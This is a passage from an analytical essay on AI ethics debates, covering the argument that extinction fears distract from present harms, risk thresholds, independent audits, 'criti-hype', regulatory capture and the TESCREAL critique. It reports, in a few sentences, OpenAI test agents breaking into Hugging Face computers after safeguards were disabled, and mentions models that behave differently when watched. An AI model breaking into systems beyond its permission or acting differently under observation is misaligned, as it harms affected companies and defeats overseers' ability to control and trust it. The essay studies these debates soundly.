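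Rueda makes a related distinction between speculative ethics, which uses "what if?" questions to test ideas, and anticipatory ethics, which uses systematic foresight to prepare for plausible futures. In an example of his own, he imagined a very cheap and perfectly safe pill that made people far more moral than anyone is now. He argued that even with this pill, a programme of moral enhancement to limit climate change would run into severe problems of distribution and cooperation. The scenario is useful even though it is unlikely, because a programme that would struggle with a perfect pill would struggle more with a real one.

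A scenario can also stay useful after its prediction fails. In 1974 the American psychiatrist Willard Gaylin predicted that hospitals would keep large numbers of brain-dead bodies on life support to supply organs and blood and for use in experiments. Schick explains that this never happened, partly because such bodies seldom last more than days or weeks without intensive effort. But surgeons had only recently begun to transplant organs from brain-dead patients, and Gaylin's scenario made readers ask whether their unease was about the number of bodies or the practice itself. Schick thinks the article is still worth reading for that reason, but admits that people could easily have taken it as a forecast and been frightened by something that was not coming.

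Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, defend speculation as a way to make present injustices easier to see. They describe work on artificial placentas, which cannot currently replace pregnancy. One scholar imagined the device in today's hospitals, with white women choosing whether to use it and doctors pressuring Black women into using it. The scenario draws attention to existing unequal treatment in maternity care. Johnson and Romanis ask people who write such scenarios to avoid technological determinism, the belief that a technology will arrive and change society whatever people decide. Even a careful scenario can only suggest what to investigate, and evidence that doctors pressure Black women into treatments today has to come from the hospitals themselves.

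## The distraction argument about AI, and the replies to it

Nordmann complained mainly about philosophers who spent their time on unlikely futures. Critics of AI have made a similar complaint about more powerful people, including research funders, newspaper editors and members of parliament. These critics disagree about what talk of distant futures takes away.

### From a research blind spot to a parliamentary report

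In October 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, published *There is a blind spot in AI research* in *Nature*. They wrote that fears about the future of AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Hospitals, courts and police forces relied on such systems, yet there was no agreed method for studying their long-term effects on the population.

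One of Crawford and Calo's examples was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It had learned from the records of a hospital that always sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well, so it rated them as low-risk. A doctor who followed the program would have sent some of the most vulnerable patients home. Crawford and Calo wanted research that follows a system from its design into daily use and considers everyone it affects.

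The argument reached a much larger audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. Two months later, as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recounts, hundreds of prominent people signed a sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written the paper, objected within days. They said the harms of AI came from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data and flooding the internet with synthetic text. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks for AI-generated material, but thought that talk of "powerful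 digital minds" overshadowed these proposals. Their complaint was about public debate and the regulation that follows from it.

A *Nature* editorial of June 2023, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, sided with the critics. It added that alarm about extinction let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of regulation while other communities had no part in it. In *Scientific American* that August, Alex Hanna and Bender listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as dangers of products already on sale. They said much of the research behind the extinction warnings was poor science, and urged policymakers to rely on scholars who study how AI affects people. In this version of the argument, the distraction causes those scholars to lose standing as experts.

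The Communications and Digital Committee of the British House of Lords was more moderate. Its report of February 2024 concluded that the government had shifted too far towards high-stakes safety and should rebalance its strategy. The committee thought existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten, whereas cyberattacks, child abuse imagery and disinformation needed immediate attention. It still said ministers had a duty to keep watching for existential risks.

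Some of these losses are more plausible than others. Public concern can grow, since a person who starts to worry about extinction can go on worrying about deepfakes. Legislatures have limited time, so a committee that holds ten hearings a year and gives six to superintelligence has four left for everything else. Experts' standing is partly relative, so one group may lose influence just because journalists call another group first. Evidence that the public worries about both kinds of harm would therefore not rebut the arguments made by Hanna and Bender or by the Lords.

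### The alarm of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance of that happening within ten years above 10 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) reports that Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within three days. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said senior employees tended to be more worried than junior ones. In October the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gave a figure of about 50 percent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

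Politicians responded quickly. Andrea Miotti, who runs an organisation that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, credits Coxon with getting lawmakers' attention in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, and lists several moves towards a ban. One is a bill that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September, the same day as Coxon's post, so Sobel must have planned it earlier rather than in response to the post.

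The science writer Philip Ball became one of the best-known critics of the alarm. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, and blames journalists for not asking how Hubinger had arrived at his number. He says that fraud, child abuse imagery, breaches of copyright and political deepfakes need urgent legislation. In a longer essay for Prospect, Ball quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and warns that if people build regulation around a fantasy, "we lose sight of where the real power lies". The essay also takes up Bender's complaint that reporters treat people in the industry as authorities, whether they predict paradise or doom, and label everyone else "sceptics".

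Ball also thinks the alarm misdirects responsibility. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, and many reports said they had "gone rogue". Ball prefers the account of the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and had accidentally left a route to the internet. Staff could have switched the system off at any time if they had been paying attention. But people who fear losing control of AI worry that nobody will be paying attention. The break-in harmed a company and is also evidence about future systems. A rule requiring secure test environments would address both the present harm and the future risk.

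Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, named data centres and the use of AI in war as neglected subjects. On 20 October two Oxford professors, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), argued in *AI’s existential crisis* that the public should demand more than promises of growth from companies that warn about their own technology. Some critics, including Serazio (2026) in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, also call the warnings a sales pitch, but that is a claim about the companies’ motives and needs separate evidence.

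Bender repeated the argument in November. On the 16th, she and Hanna said in the notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, that American voters had just rejected the expansion of data centres, and that leading Democrats had responded by moving closer to the industry and to "AI safety" campaigners. Three days later Anthropic's shares began trading. Bender told the Seattle television station KIRO 7, in *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), that the money flowing into AI could help steer regulators towards hypothetical dangers. She wanted officials to listen to people who live near data centres and to workers whose employers think a machine can replace them.

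Bender had also said in an interview with El Español, *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia tell the same story, in which all-powerful AI is imminent and inevitable. "Imminent" fairly describes Coxon's view, but "inevitable" does not fit Miotti, who asks governments to prohibit such AI.

The distraction argument also has supporters who want less regulation than Bender does. An essay in Persuasion argues that fear of extinction "risks drowning out the more sober public deliberation" that AI deserves. Its author is more concerned about losing AI's benefits, such as vaccines it might help design against a new virus.

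### Worries that support each other

The simplest reply is that one fear about AI seldom makes another seem less serious. Someone who hears that a company cannot control its most advanced system has a new reason to doubt its promises about privacy. The two groups also often want governments to have similar powers, such as the right to inspect a model. Price's *Big bang, low bar*, discussed below, quotes Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh as saying that decisions made now may heavily constrain later ones. For example, if a government lets companies keep their test results secret today, its successor will have less evidence to use when the systems are more dangerous.

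American policy offers some support. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests and told agencies to act against discrimination by software in housing and public benefits. The New York City Council held a hearing on the dangers of AI in October 2026, at which Coxon testified. According to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*, the proposals before the council included disclosure of information about AI tools, outside approval for systems used in the city, and rewards for whistleblowers. All three could help a tenant rejected by a biased program. But even when a policy covers both problems, officials may act on only one.

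In some cases, focusing on one concern has also excluded people who held the other. Before the British government's summit on AI safety in November 2023, more than 100 organisations, including trade unions and human rights groups, wrote to the prime minister that the event had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. The organisers had given most of the limited seats to governments, companies and researchers on advanced AI.

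Concerns about AI can also displace one another in argument, because opponents of regulation may attack whichever one sounds least plausible and ignore the rest. An advocate for deepfake victims might then lose support because a minister associates all criticism of AI with robots taking over. People who fear extinction sometimes make the reverse complaint, that disputes about biased software have made officials impatient with the whole subject of safety. These are reasons to present the concerns separately in some meetings, but they don't show that either one is a distraction.

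### How low a probability still deserves attention

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) answers the *Nature* editorial with a rule from risk management: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He accuses the editors of overlooking this rule when they dismissed warnings of extinction as "fearmongering narratives". He argues that they would have needed to be extremely confident that AI won't cause a disaster, and that they could not have had the expertise for such confidence, though he does not claim to know that it will cause one.

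His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the evening before that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

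Price suggests the safety of commercial flying as a standard for AI, which might endanger eight billion people. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day, or 36.5 million a year, and he assumes about three serious accidents a year. That is about one accident in 12 million flights, which he rounds to 1 in 10 million. He calls this a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species.

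The number is less exact than it looks, because it applies to a single flight and nobody knows what the equivalent would be for AI. It might be the release of a new model, or a year of using all the models together. And if the standard is expected deaths, 1 in 10 million is far too generous. NASA's target implied an average of 7 ÷ 100,000 deaths per launch, or 0.00007. For a danger to eight billion people to cause no more deaths than this on average, its probability would have to be

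0.00007 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 114 trillion.

No one could show that a risk was that small, so a strict version of the rule would forbid almost any new technology that someone could connect to extinction. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward that almost certainly won't arrive. Price accepts that this is a problem, but says it does not matter here because the probabilities that AI researchers give are far from tiny.

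Published forecasts support him. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that in 2023 nine forecasters gave a 30.5 percent chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. In a study of 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, the estimate for extinction by the end of this century was 0.38 percent. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 1 in 20,000 a year, still some 500 times Price's limit if one year counts as one flight.

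The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom the newspaper interviewed, thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but she concludes from the wide spread that "we are clueless". That is not a reason to set the danger aside, because someone who has no idea how likely a disaster is can't be sure that its probability is below 1 in 10 million. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* similarly argues that forecasts more than about five years ahead are almost useless for policy, and that estimates should start from the historical rate of human extinction, which is zero. But every species has an extinction rate of zero until it dies out. Humanity's long survival is good evidence about the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, but little evidence about the risk from machines that nobody has built before.

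Price's argument has two other limits. First, it depends on listening to experts, and Bender and Ball dispute who the experts are. He can reply that leading scientists are on both sides, and that serious concern from some of them is enough because a mistaken dismissal would do so much harm. Second, it assumes that a false alarm does little harm by comparison. If a ban delayed a vaccine during a pandemic, a fear raised in Persuasion, millions of people could die. That is still far fewer than eight billion deaths, but the harm from a false alarm would no longer be negligible.

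The rule also identifies only which risks people may not ignore. At the New York hearing, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 percent, since "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". That is a sensible answer when deciding whether to release a model. But a minister with one budget for extinction risks and benefit fraud needs to know the probability and how much of the danger her money could remove. Price therefore has a good answer to editors who told people to stop talking about doomsday, but much less to say to the Lords, who wanted a different balance.

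### Whether the argument assumes that the danger is small

If a town council spent an evening discussing a dam upstream, a councillor might complain that this was a distraction from potholes, which injure somebody every month. Whether he is right depends almost entirely on how dangerous the dam is. If engineers think it has a 10 percent chance of bursting within ten years, it deserves the council's attention more than the potholes do. So he can't show that the dam deserves little attention by calling it a distraction, because calling it that already assumes it does.

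Supporters of work on existential risk say the distraction argument about AI is flawed. Torben Swoboda and colleagues take it up in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) because critics had made it mostly in newspapers and few academics had examined it closely. They reconstruct it step by step, along with two other arguments. The Argument from Human Frailty holds that the danger lies in the people who build and use AI. The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument holds that people would have many chances to notice a dangerous system and stop it.

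Ball uses all three arguments, and his articles are easier to assess if they are kept apart. He says that talk of extinction is a smokescreen, that OpenAI's poor security caused the break-in at Hugging Face, and that staff could have switched the system off. If the last claim holds for more powerful systems, it gives the reason the councillor left out for thinking the danger is small. But the case then depends on whether people could switch off such a system, and the word "distraction" adds nothing to it.

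The Lords committee argued that the risk is low, rather than simply assuming it as some critics do, but its wording was less reassuring than it may sound. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean a chance of 80 to 90 percent. If the committee meant the same when it called extinction highly unlikely within a decade, it left open a chance of 10 to 20 percent, which is no lower than the figure Hubinger gave two years later. The committee surely meant a smaller chance, but a danger can be improbable in the ordinary sense and still be likely enough to cause serious concern.

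A critic can also defend the argument without estimating the risk, by considering what attention can achieve. She might say that a legislator can do something about benefit software this year but has no idea what law would prevent a superintelligence from killing anyone. This defense was fairly convincing when the danger was entirely hypothetical, but it is less so now that legislators have specific proposals before them, such as secure testing and outside approval.

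### Attempts to join the two concerns

Some researchers think the two camps have misdescribed their disagreement. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argue that "near-term" and "long-term" run together four separate questions:

- Capabilities: does the work concern present systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it concern immediate effects or effects many years away?
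- Certainty: are the effects well understood or speculative?
- Extremity: does it concern effects of every size or only the very largest?

A historian who studies how today's recommendation software might weaken democracy over fifty years is working on near-term capabilities but long-term impacts, which are uncertain and possibly extreme. An engineer who tests whether a model released last week can help make a biological weapon is studying a present system whose effect could be immediate but extreme. The usual labels, "near-term" and "long-term", fit neither. This helps to explain why *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a paper by Müller and Spielkamp that sets out AlgorithmWatch's position, opposes a focus on AGI yet takes long-term risks seriously. The organisation mainly wants to know who is responsible for a system, which matters for both present and future systems.

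Clearer labels won't settle every dispute. Two people may agree that a danger is uncertain and extreme, and still disagree about how much money to spend on uncertain dangers.

In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas propose a way for researchers to work together despite such differences. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observed that judges often agree on a verdict without agreeing on the principle behind it. Stix and Maas think researchers could agree on AI policies in the same way. One of their examples is protecting public discussion from manipulation. A researcher worried about the next election and another worried about whether society will be able to reason well when AGI arrives can both support this.

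Such an agreement works best while the measure is simple. Suppose both researchers support a law against political deepfakes, and the government later offers to enforce it either with full staff during election campaigns or with half the staff all year. Their reasons then matter, because the first cares most about campaigns and the second about the public's long-term habits.

### A path from present harms to catastrophe

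The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), she contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system takes over in a sudden and obvious event, with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover from a shock.

She illustrates the second path with a scenario in which AI-made propaganda leaves people unable to agree on basic facts. Insecure AI systems spread through power grids and other infrastructure, surveillance erodes trust and rights, and automation unsettles the economy. None of these would end civilisation. But then attackers use AI to disable electricity networks in several regions at once. Governments that citizens no longer trust cannot organise a response, shortages lead to violence, and conflicts spread between states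 until the damage is irreversible.

A calculation with an invented formula shows why harms that look minor one at a time could matter together. Suppose a society has resilience *R*, and the chance of a shock large enough to overwhelm it is *e*^(−*R*).

| Harms that have each lowered *R* by 1 | Resilience | Chance that a shock overwhelms society |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| One | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
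| Three | 7 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Five | 5 | 1 in 150 |

A regulator who studied only the first harm would see a tiny risk grow slightly. All five harms together multiply the risk by almost 150. The result depends on the formula, and nobody has measured a society's resilience in this way. But the example shows how Kasirzadeh's claim could be true even though no single harm comes close to causing a catastrophe.

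If Kasirzadeh is right, a person who works on disinformation is also working on existential risk, and much of the dispute about distraction disappears. The weak point in her scenario is the last step, because an existential catastrophe has to be permanent, and broken trust and blackouts would not obviously cause a permanent collapse. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans, and the population recovered within a few centuries. Her defenders could answer that people who depended on AI for food and power might no longer have the skills to start again, but that is a further assumption.

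Her account also covers some present harms better than others. Insecure software in a power grid clearly makes society more fragile. But a credit program that gives women slightly lower limits would be unjust even if it had no effect on the risk of collapse, so an argument for correcting it that relies only on preventing collapse is weak.

### Independent audits as a test case

Both camps support independent audits, and New York City already requires one kind. Since 2023, employers there who use automated software to choose staff have needed an outside auditor to check it for bias every year. The auditor compares selection rates. If the software selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the women's "impact ratio" is 30% ÷ 50%, or 0.6. Employers must publish the result, but the law sets no minimum score.

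An auditor who worries about loss of control would instead visit the developer before release and test whether the model can break into a computer network, or whether it behaves differently when it seems to detect that someone is watching.

Both auditors need the same legal protections: access that a company can't withdraw, security against dismissal for reporting bad news, and penalties for firms that refuse to cooperate. The New York law shows what happens when these protections are weak. It lets employers decide whether it covers their software, and researchers who checked 391 employers in 2024 found audit reports from only 18. Campaigners for fair hiring and campaigners against superintelligence would both gain from fixing this weakness.

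The two sides disagree over which systems to audit. In October 2026 Anthropic was promoting a draft bill that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Zeteo describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal. But the threshold would miss a lot of harm. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which used an automated calculation to accuse welfare recipients of owing money, unlawfully took about 750 million Australian dollars from some 380,000 people. That is roughly half a billion US dollars, so the financial damage alone would not have met the bill's threshold.

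Audits of advanced AI and of present-day technology can also compete for staff. Suppose an audit office has ten auditors who each work 200 days a year, and that checking an advanced model takes 250 days of work while checking a hiring program takes 10. The office could check 25 hiring programs in the time it takes to check one advanced model, and eight advanced models would take up its whole year. The government could reduce this competition by charging companies for their audits and hiring more auditors. The two jobs also need different skills, so a statistician who is good at measuring bias might not have been testing for cyberattacks anyway. The competition would be worst in a small office that expected the same few people to do both.

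The auditors would also disagree about publication. Job applicants need to see the results of a bias audit to challenge a decision, but a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon should stay secret because it could serve as instructions. A law could require publication by default and let officials withhold dangerous details. Companies would then have a reason to describe embarrassing findings as dangerous, so someone independent would have to check those claims too.

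## Who gains from talk of superintelligence: arguments from money and ideology

A company that is allowed to keep dangerous findings secret has a reason to exaggerate how dangerous they are. Some critics suspect that warnings about superintelligence similarly help AI companies by advertising their products, attracting investors and giving the companies a say in their own regulation. Other critics emphasize belief more than money, and trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of ideologies descended from eugenics. Either argument could be right even if present harms got all the attention they deserve.

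### Criti-hype

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and spreads them as cause for fear rather than hope. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* gives an example from social media. Many people blamed the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's 2016 victory on Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used Facebook data to target voters. The journalist Joseph Bernstein replied that this alarm supported Facebook's sales pitch, since adverts that could swing an election could presumably also sell products.

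Vinsel was mostly criticising outsiders. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained in 2024 about academics who denounce the harms of technology in public but choose to study fashionable inventions that hardly anyone uses yet. The writer Richard Seymour applied the word to the industry's own staff. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published eight days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Seymour argued that a machine able to destroy humanity also sounds like a machine worth an enormous investment. He thinks Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, but that it helps their industry anyway.

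Companies can also cite the danger as a reason to keep building, arguing that if conscientious people don't develop superintelligence, unscrupulous people will. Seymour sums this up as "The risk is the justification", and notes that such fears were part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to Google's DeepMind. The reasoning is weak because every company in the race can use it, and they cannot all be the most careful.

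Seymour's argument also depends on the danger being unreal, because a true warning isn't hype. He says that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that people who fear superintelligence mistake a regular pattern in its outputs for a purpose that can cause things. But a chess program has no inner life either, and its opponents still do well to assume that it is trying to win. Seymour allows that talk of goals can predict what a model does in situations that researchers have tested, but the safety question is what it does in other situations, which the thermostat comparison doesn't address.

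### Whether fear sells

The advertising claim is older than Coxon's resignation. Techdirt quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote that scaring off customers "isn't a concern" when a company is selling fearsome power. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks this is plainly wrong. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) imagines a company whose microwave oven cooks perfectly but paralyses its owners so that they can never work again, and may also kill them.

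Smith's joke is about the person AI would replace. An employer who pays that person's wages may like the part of the pitch about replacing workers. Nobody wants extinction, so if warnings of it help a company, they must do so indirectly, by persuading investors that its technology is powerful.

A calculation with invented figures shows how a warning about superintelligence could raise a company's value. Investors think the company has a 5 percent chance of building a superintelligence worth $10 trillion, and that it will otherwise be worth $200 billion. On average, that makes it worth $690 billion. A warning then convinces them that the chance is 10 percent, but also that a quarter of such machines would kill everyone, including the shareholders. The average rises to $930 billion, because the higher chance of building the machine adds more value than the danger removes. The gain disappears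 if investors also see more than about a one-in-three chance that governments will respond by banning the machine.

So the same warning can attract investment while a ban seems unlikely and deter it once a ban seems likely. Zeteo reports that many people suspect the forecasts of doom are meant to raise share prices before the companies' stock-market listings, and that Coxon denied taking part in a "marketing stunt". He was demanding that the companies stop, so his message was a poor way to raise their value.

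### Responsibility and the machine that "went rogue"

Warnings can also shift blame away from companies. In Jaiswal's summary of their paper, Gebru and Torres say that companies present AI systems as if they were people, and so escape accountability for exploiting workers and deceiving users. The companies can also call themselves "AI safety" organisations while releasing unsafe products. Seymour makes a similar point about the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to a summary of his essay in the Italian weekly Internazionale, the programs did what OpenAI had set them up to do, and the story of an escape made them look more powerful.

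Companies do sometimes try to blame the machine. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard the case of Jake Moffatt, whom Air Canada's website chatbot had misinformed about refunds on bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay. Companies can try this excuse even with simple software, since the airline's argument didn't depend on any claim about superintelligence.

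Public warnings may even make the excuse harder to use. Courts often ask whether a company could have foreseen the harm it caused, and a company whose staff have spent years predicting that its systems will escape control would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen this. The argument is stronger when development is made to look like something nobody chose. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticises technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to make it safe. If it were inevitable, no one would be to blame for building it. But this criticism doesn't apply to people who warn about superintelligence in order to have it prohibited.

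### What the companies have done

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they serve its interests instead of the public's. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect, argues that the AI industry has set the terms of debate by promoting the myth of exceptionally clever men whose inventions nobody else can understand. People with very different politics make the same charge. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators, to the detriment of start-ups.

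If warnings mainly serve the companies' interests, the companies should behave in certain ways:

- They should speak of danger in general terms but oppose laws that would soon restrict them.
- The laws they do support should burden smaller rivals more than themselves.
- They should delay a product only when the delay costs them little.
- Other companies that profit from AI should issue similar warnings.

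OpenAI's behaviour has often matched the first prediction. Sam Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring official approval before a release would be "disastrous". In March 2025 the company asked the White House to give AI developers relief from state laws. That August its president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict state rules.

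Anthropic fits this argument less well. In June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, although it would have spared his company much trouble. Anthropic also backed California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Anthropic arguably risked little by supporting SB 53, because it already published such plans and the maximum fine is $1 million. But its own draft bill, which would let regulators block a dangerous model, could cost it far more than a fine.

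SB 53 is also poor evidence for Sacks's version of capture. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so most start-ups are exempt from them. A subtler form of capture would be to get a weak law passed early to prevent a stronger one. SB 53 defines a catastrophe by the same thresholds as Anthropic's draft bill, so both leave out most of the harms that Bender and Gebru worry about. A company would want that if it expected to be sued over ordinary harms, but also if it sincerely thought that catastrophes were the urgent problem.

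Delays are similarly hard to interpret. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a free, downloadable model for more safety tests, then released it less than a month later. OpenAI gave up little by waiting, so the delay is weak evidence of sincerity. Amodei's proposals of September 2026 committed Anthropic unilaterally only to admitting outside evaluators, and made any slowdown depend on agreements with rivals and governments. A coordinated slowdown might protect the leading companies. But a company that cared only about sales would have little reason to invite in outsiders who might report that its product was unsafe.

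The fourth prediction fails. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for advanced AI, profits from the boom at least as much as Anthropic does, yet its head, Jensen Huang, complained in June 2025 that Amodei thought AI so scary that only Anthropic should build it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests heavily in AI, says that it saves lives and that people are wrong to delay it. If fear were reliably good for business, both men would be spreading it. Reassurance may suit Nvidia and alarm may suit Anthropic, but a theory that can explain any statement by the speaker's interests can't show which statements are false.

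Some critics on the left dislike the industry but think "hype" is the wrong accusation. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, call that accusation dangerously inadequate when officials are revoking visas because AI tools have flagged someone's speech. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* criticizes left-wing magazines for treating AI as mere word-guessing and letting the right make decisions about a serious threat. Seymour can accept part of this, since he argues that employers can use the threat of automation to hold down wages even when the machines cannot yet do the work.

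### The seven ideologies

A company may pursue a goal because its leaders believe in it as well as because it is profitable. The computer scientist Cal Newport takes this view in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic cannot build superintelligence but keep trying because of an ideological commitment.

Gebru and Torres give the most detailed account of what that ideology might be. They published it in *First Monday* in April 2024, after introducing the acronym TESCREAL in talks and articles the year before. In Truthdig's public conversation *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said the acronym began as a way to save space, because the two kept having to explain that some influential person belonged to several movements at once. Nick Bostrom, for instance, was a transhumanist who took part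 in the extropian movement, expected a singularity and helped found longtermism. His Oxford institute also shared offices with effective altruists.

| Ideology | Central idea | A person associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should be free to use technology to go beyond human limits | Julian Huxley |
| Extropianism | An early organised form of transhumanism that favours unlimited growth and expansion | Max More |
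| Singularitarianism | Machines will soon improve themselves so fast that human history changes completely | Ray Kurzweil |
| Cosmism (the modern kind) | Humans or their successors should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism (an online community, not the older philosophy) | People can train themselves to reason and decide better | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can | Peter Singer |
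| Longtermism | Effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics | William MacAskill |

Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle. In Torres's account, people who welcome AGI and people who fear it want much the same future, full of digital minds and space colonies, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. This explains why the strongest warnings about AGI and the biggest promises for it often come from the same circles.

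### The claimed descent from eugenics

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Its supporters wanted people with traits they admired to have more children, and people they considered unfit to have fewer or none. California alone sterilised more than 20,000 people under eugenics laws. Supporters of the second wave hope to improve people within a single generation through genetic engineering and other technologies, and usually say that individuals should make the choices. Gebru and Torres count transhumanism as part of this second wave and doubt that it has broken with the first.

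According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres use three kinds of source: the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of money and connections, and histories of eugenics. They cite Huxley's role in Britain's Eugenics Society. He was its president from 1959 to 1962, after his essay on transhumanism, but he had been its vice-president two decades earlier. They also point out that the modern movements share members and donors, and that their members predict either paradise or apocalypse, as some religions do. They find the prejudices of the old eugenicists in these movements, including a preoccupation with IQ and approving citations of Charles Murray, who became notorious for suggesting that genes partly explain differences in average IQ between racial groups. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for an email from the 1990s in which he had used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were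 less intelligent than white people.

There is good evidence that some influential people in AI think humanity should give way to something else. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* discusses an article that expressed more alarm about AI than the one by Seymour that the same magazine later published. The Obsolete piece quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, as saying that "we should not resist succession" by machines. Goertzel is equally explicit about his hopes for posthuman minds.

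A history of shared ideas doesn't show that the ideology caused the race. In 1955, two years before Huxley's essay, the Dartmouth group proposed to simulate every feature of intelligence. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with no obvious tie to Californian extropians, also names AGI as its goal. Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI don't hold these views, and claim only that the ideologies drive the race. That claim is strongest for the companies' early years. Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, both on the paper's list of wealthy supporters, put money into DeepMind when few others would, and Anthropic got hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists. Amazon has since invested billions in Anthropic, and the prospect of profit is enough to explain that investment.

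### Brennan's rebuttal and other replies

The fullest published answer is Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan grants that the label can be useful, because Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and Andreessen, who wants to accelerate it, both assume that human minds are nothing special and that intelligent life should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections.

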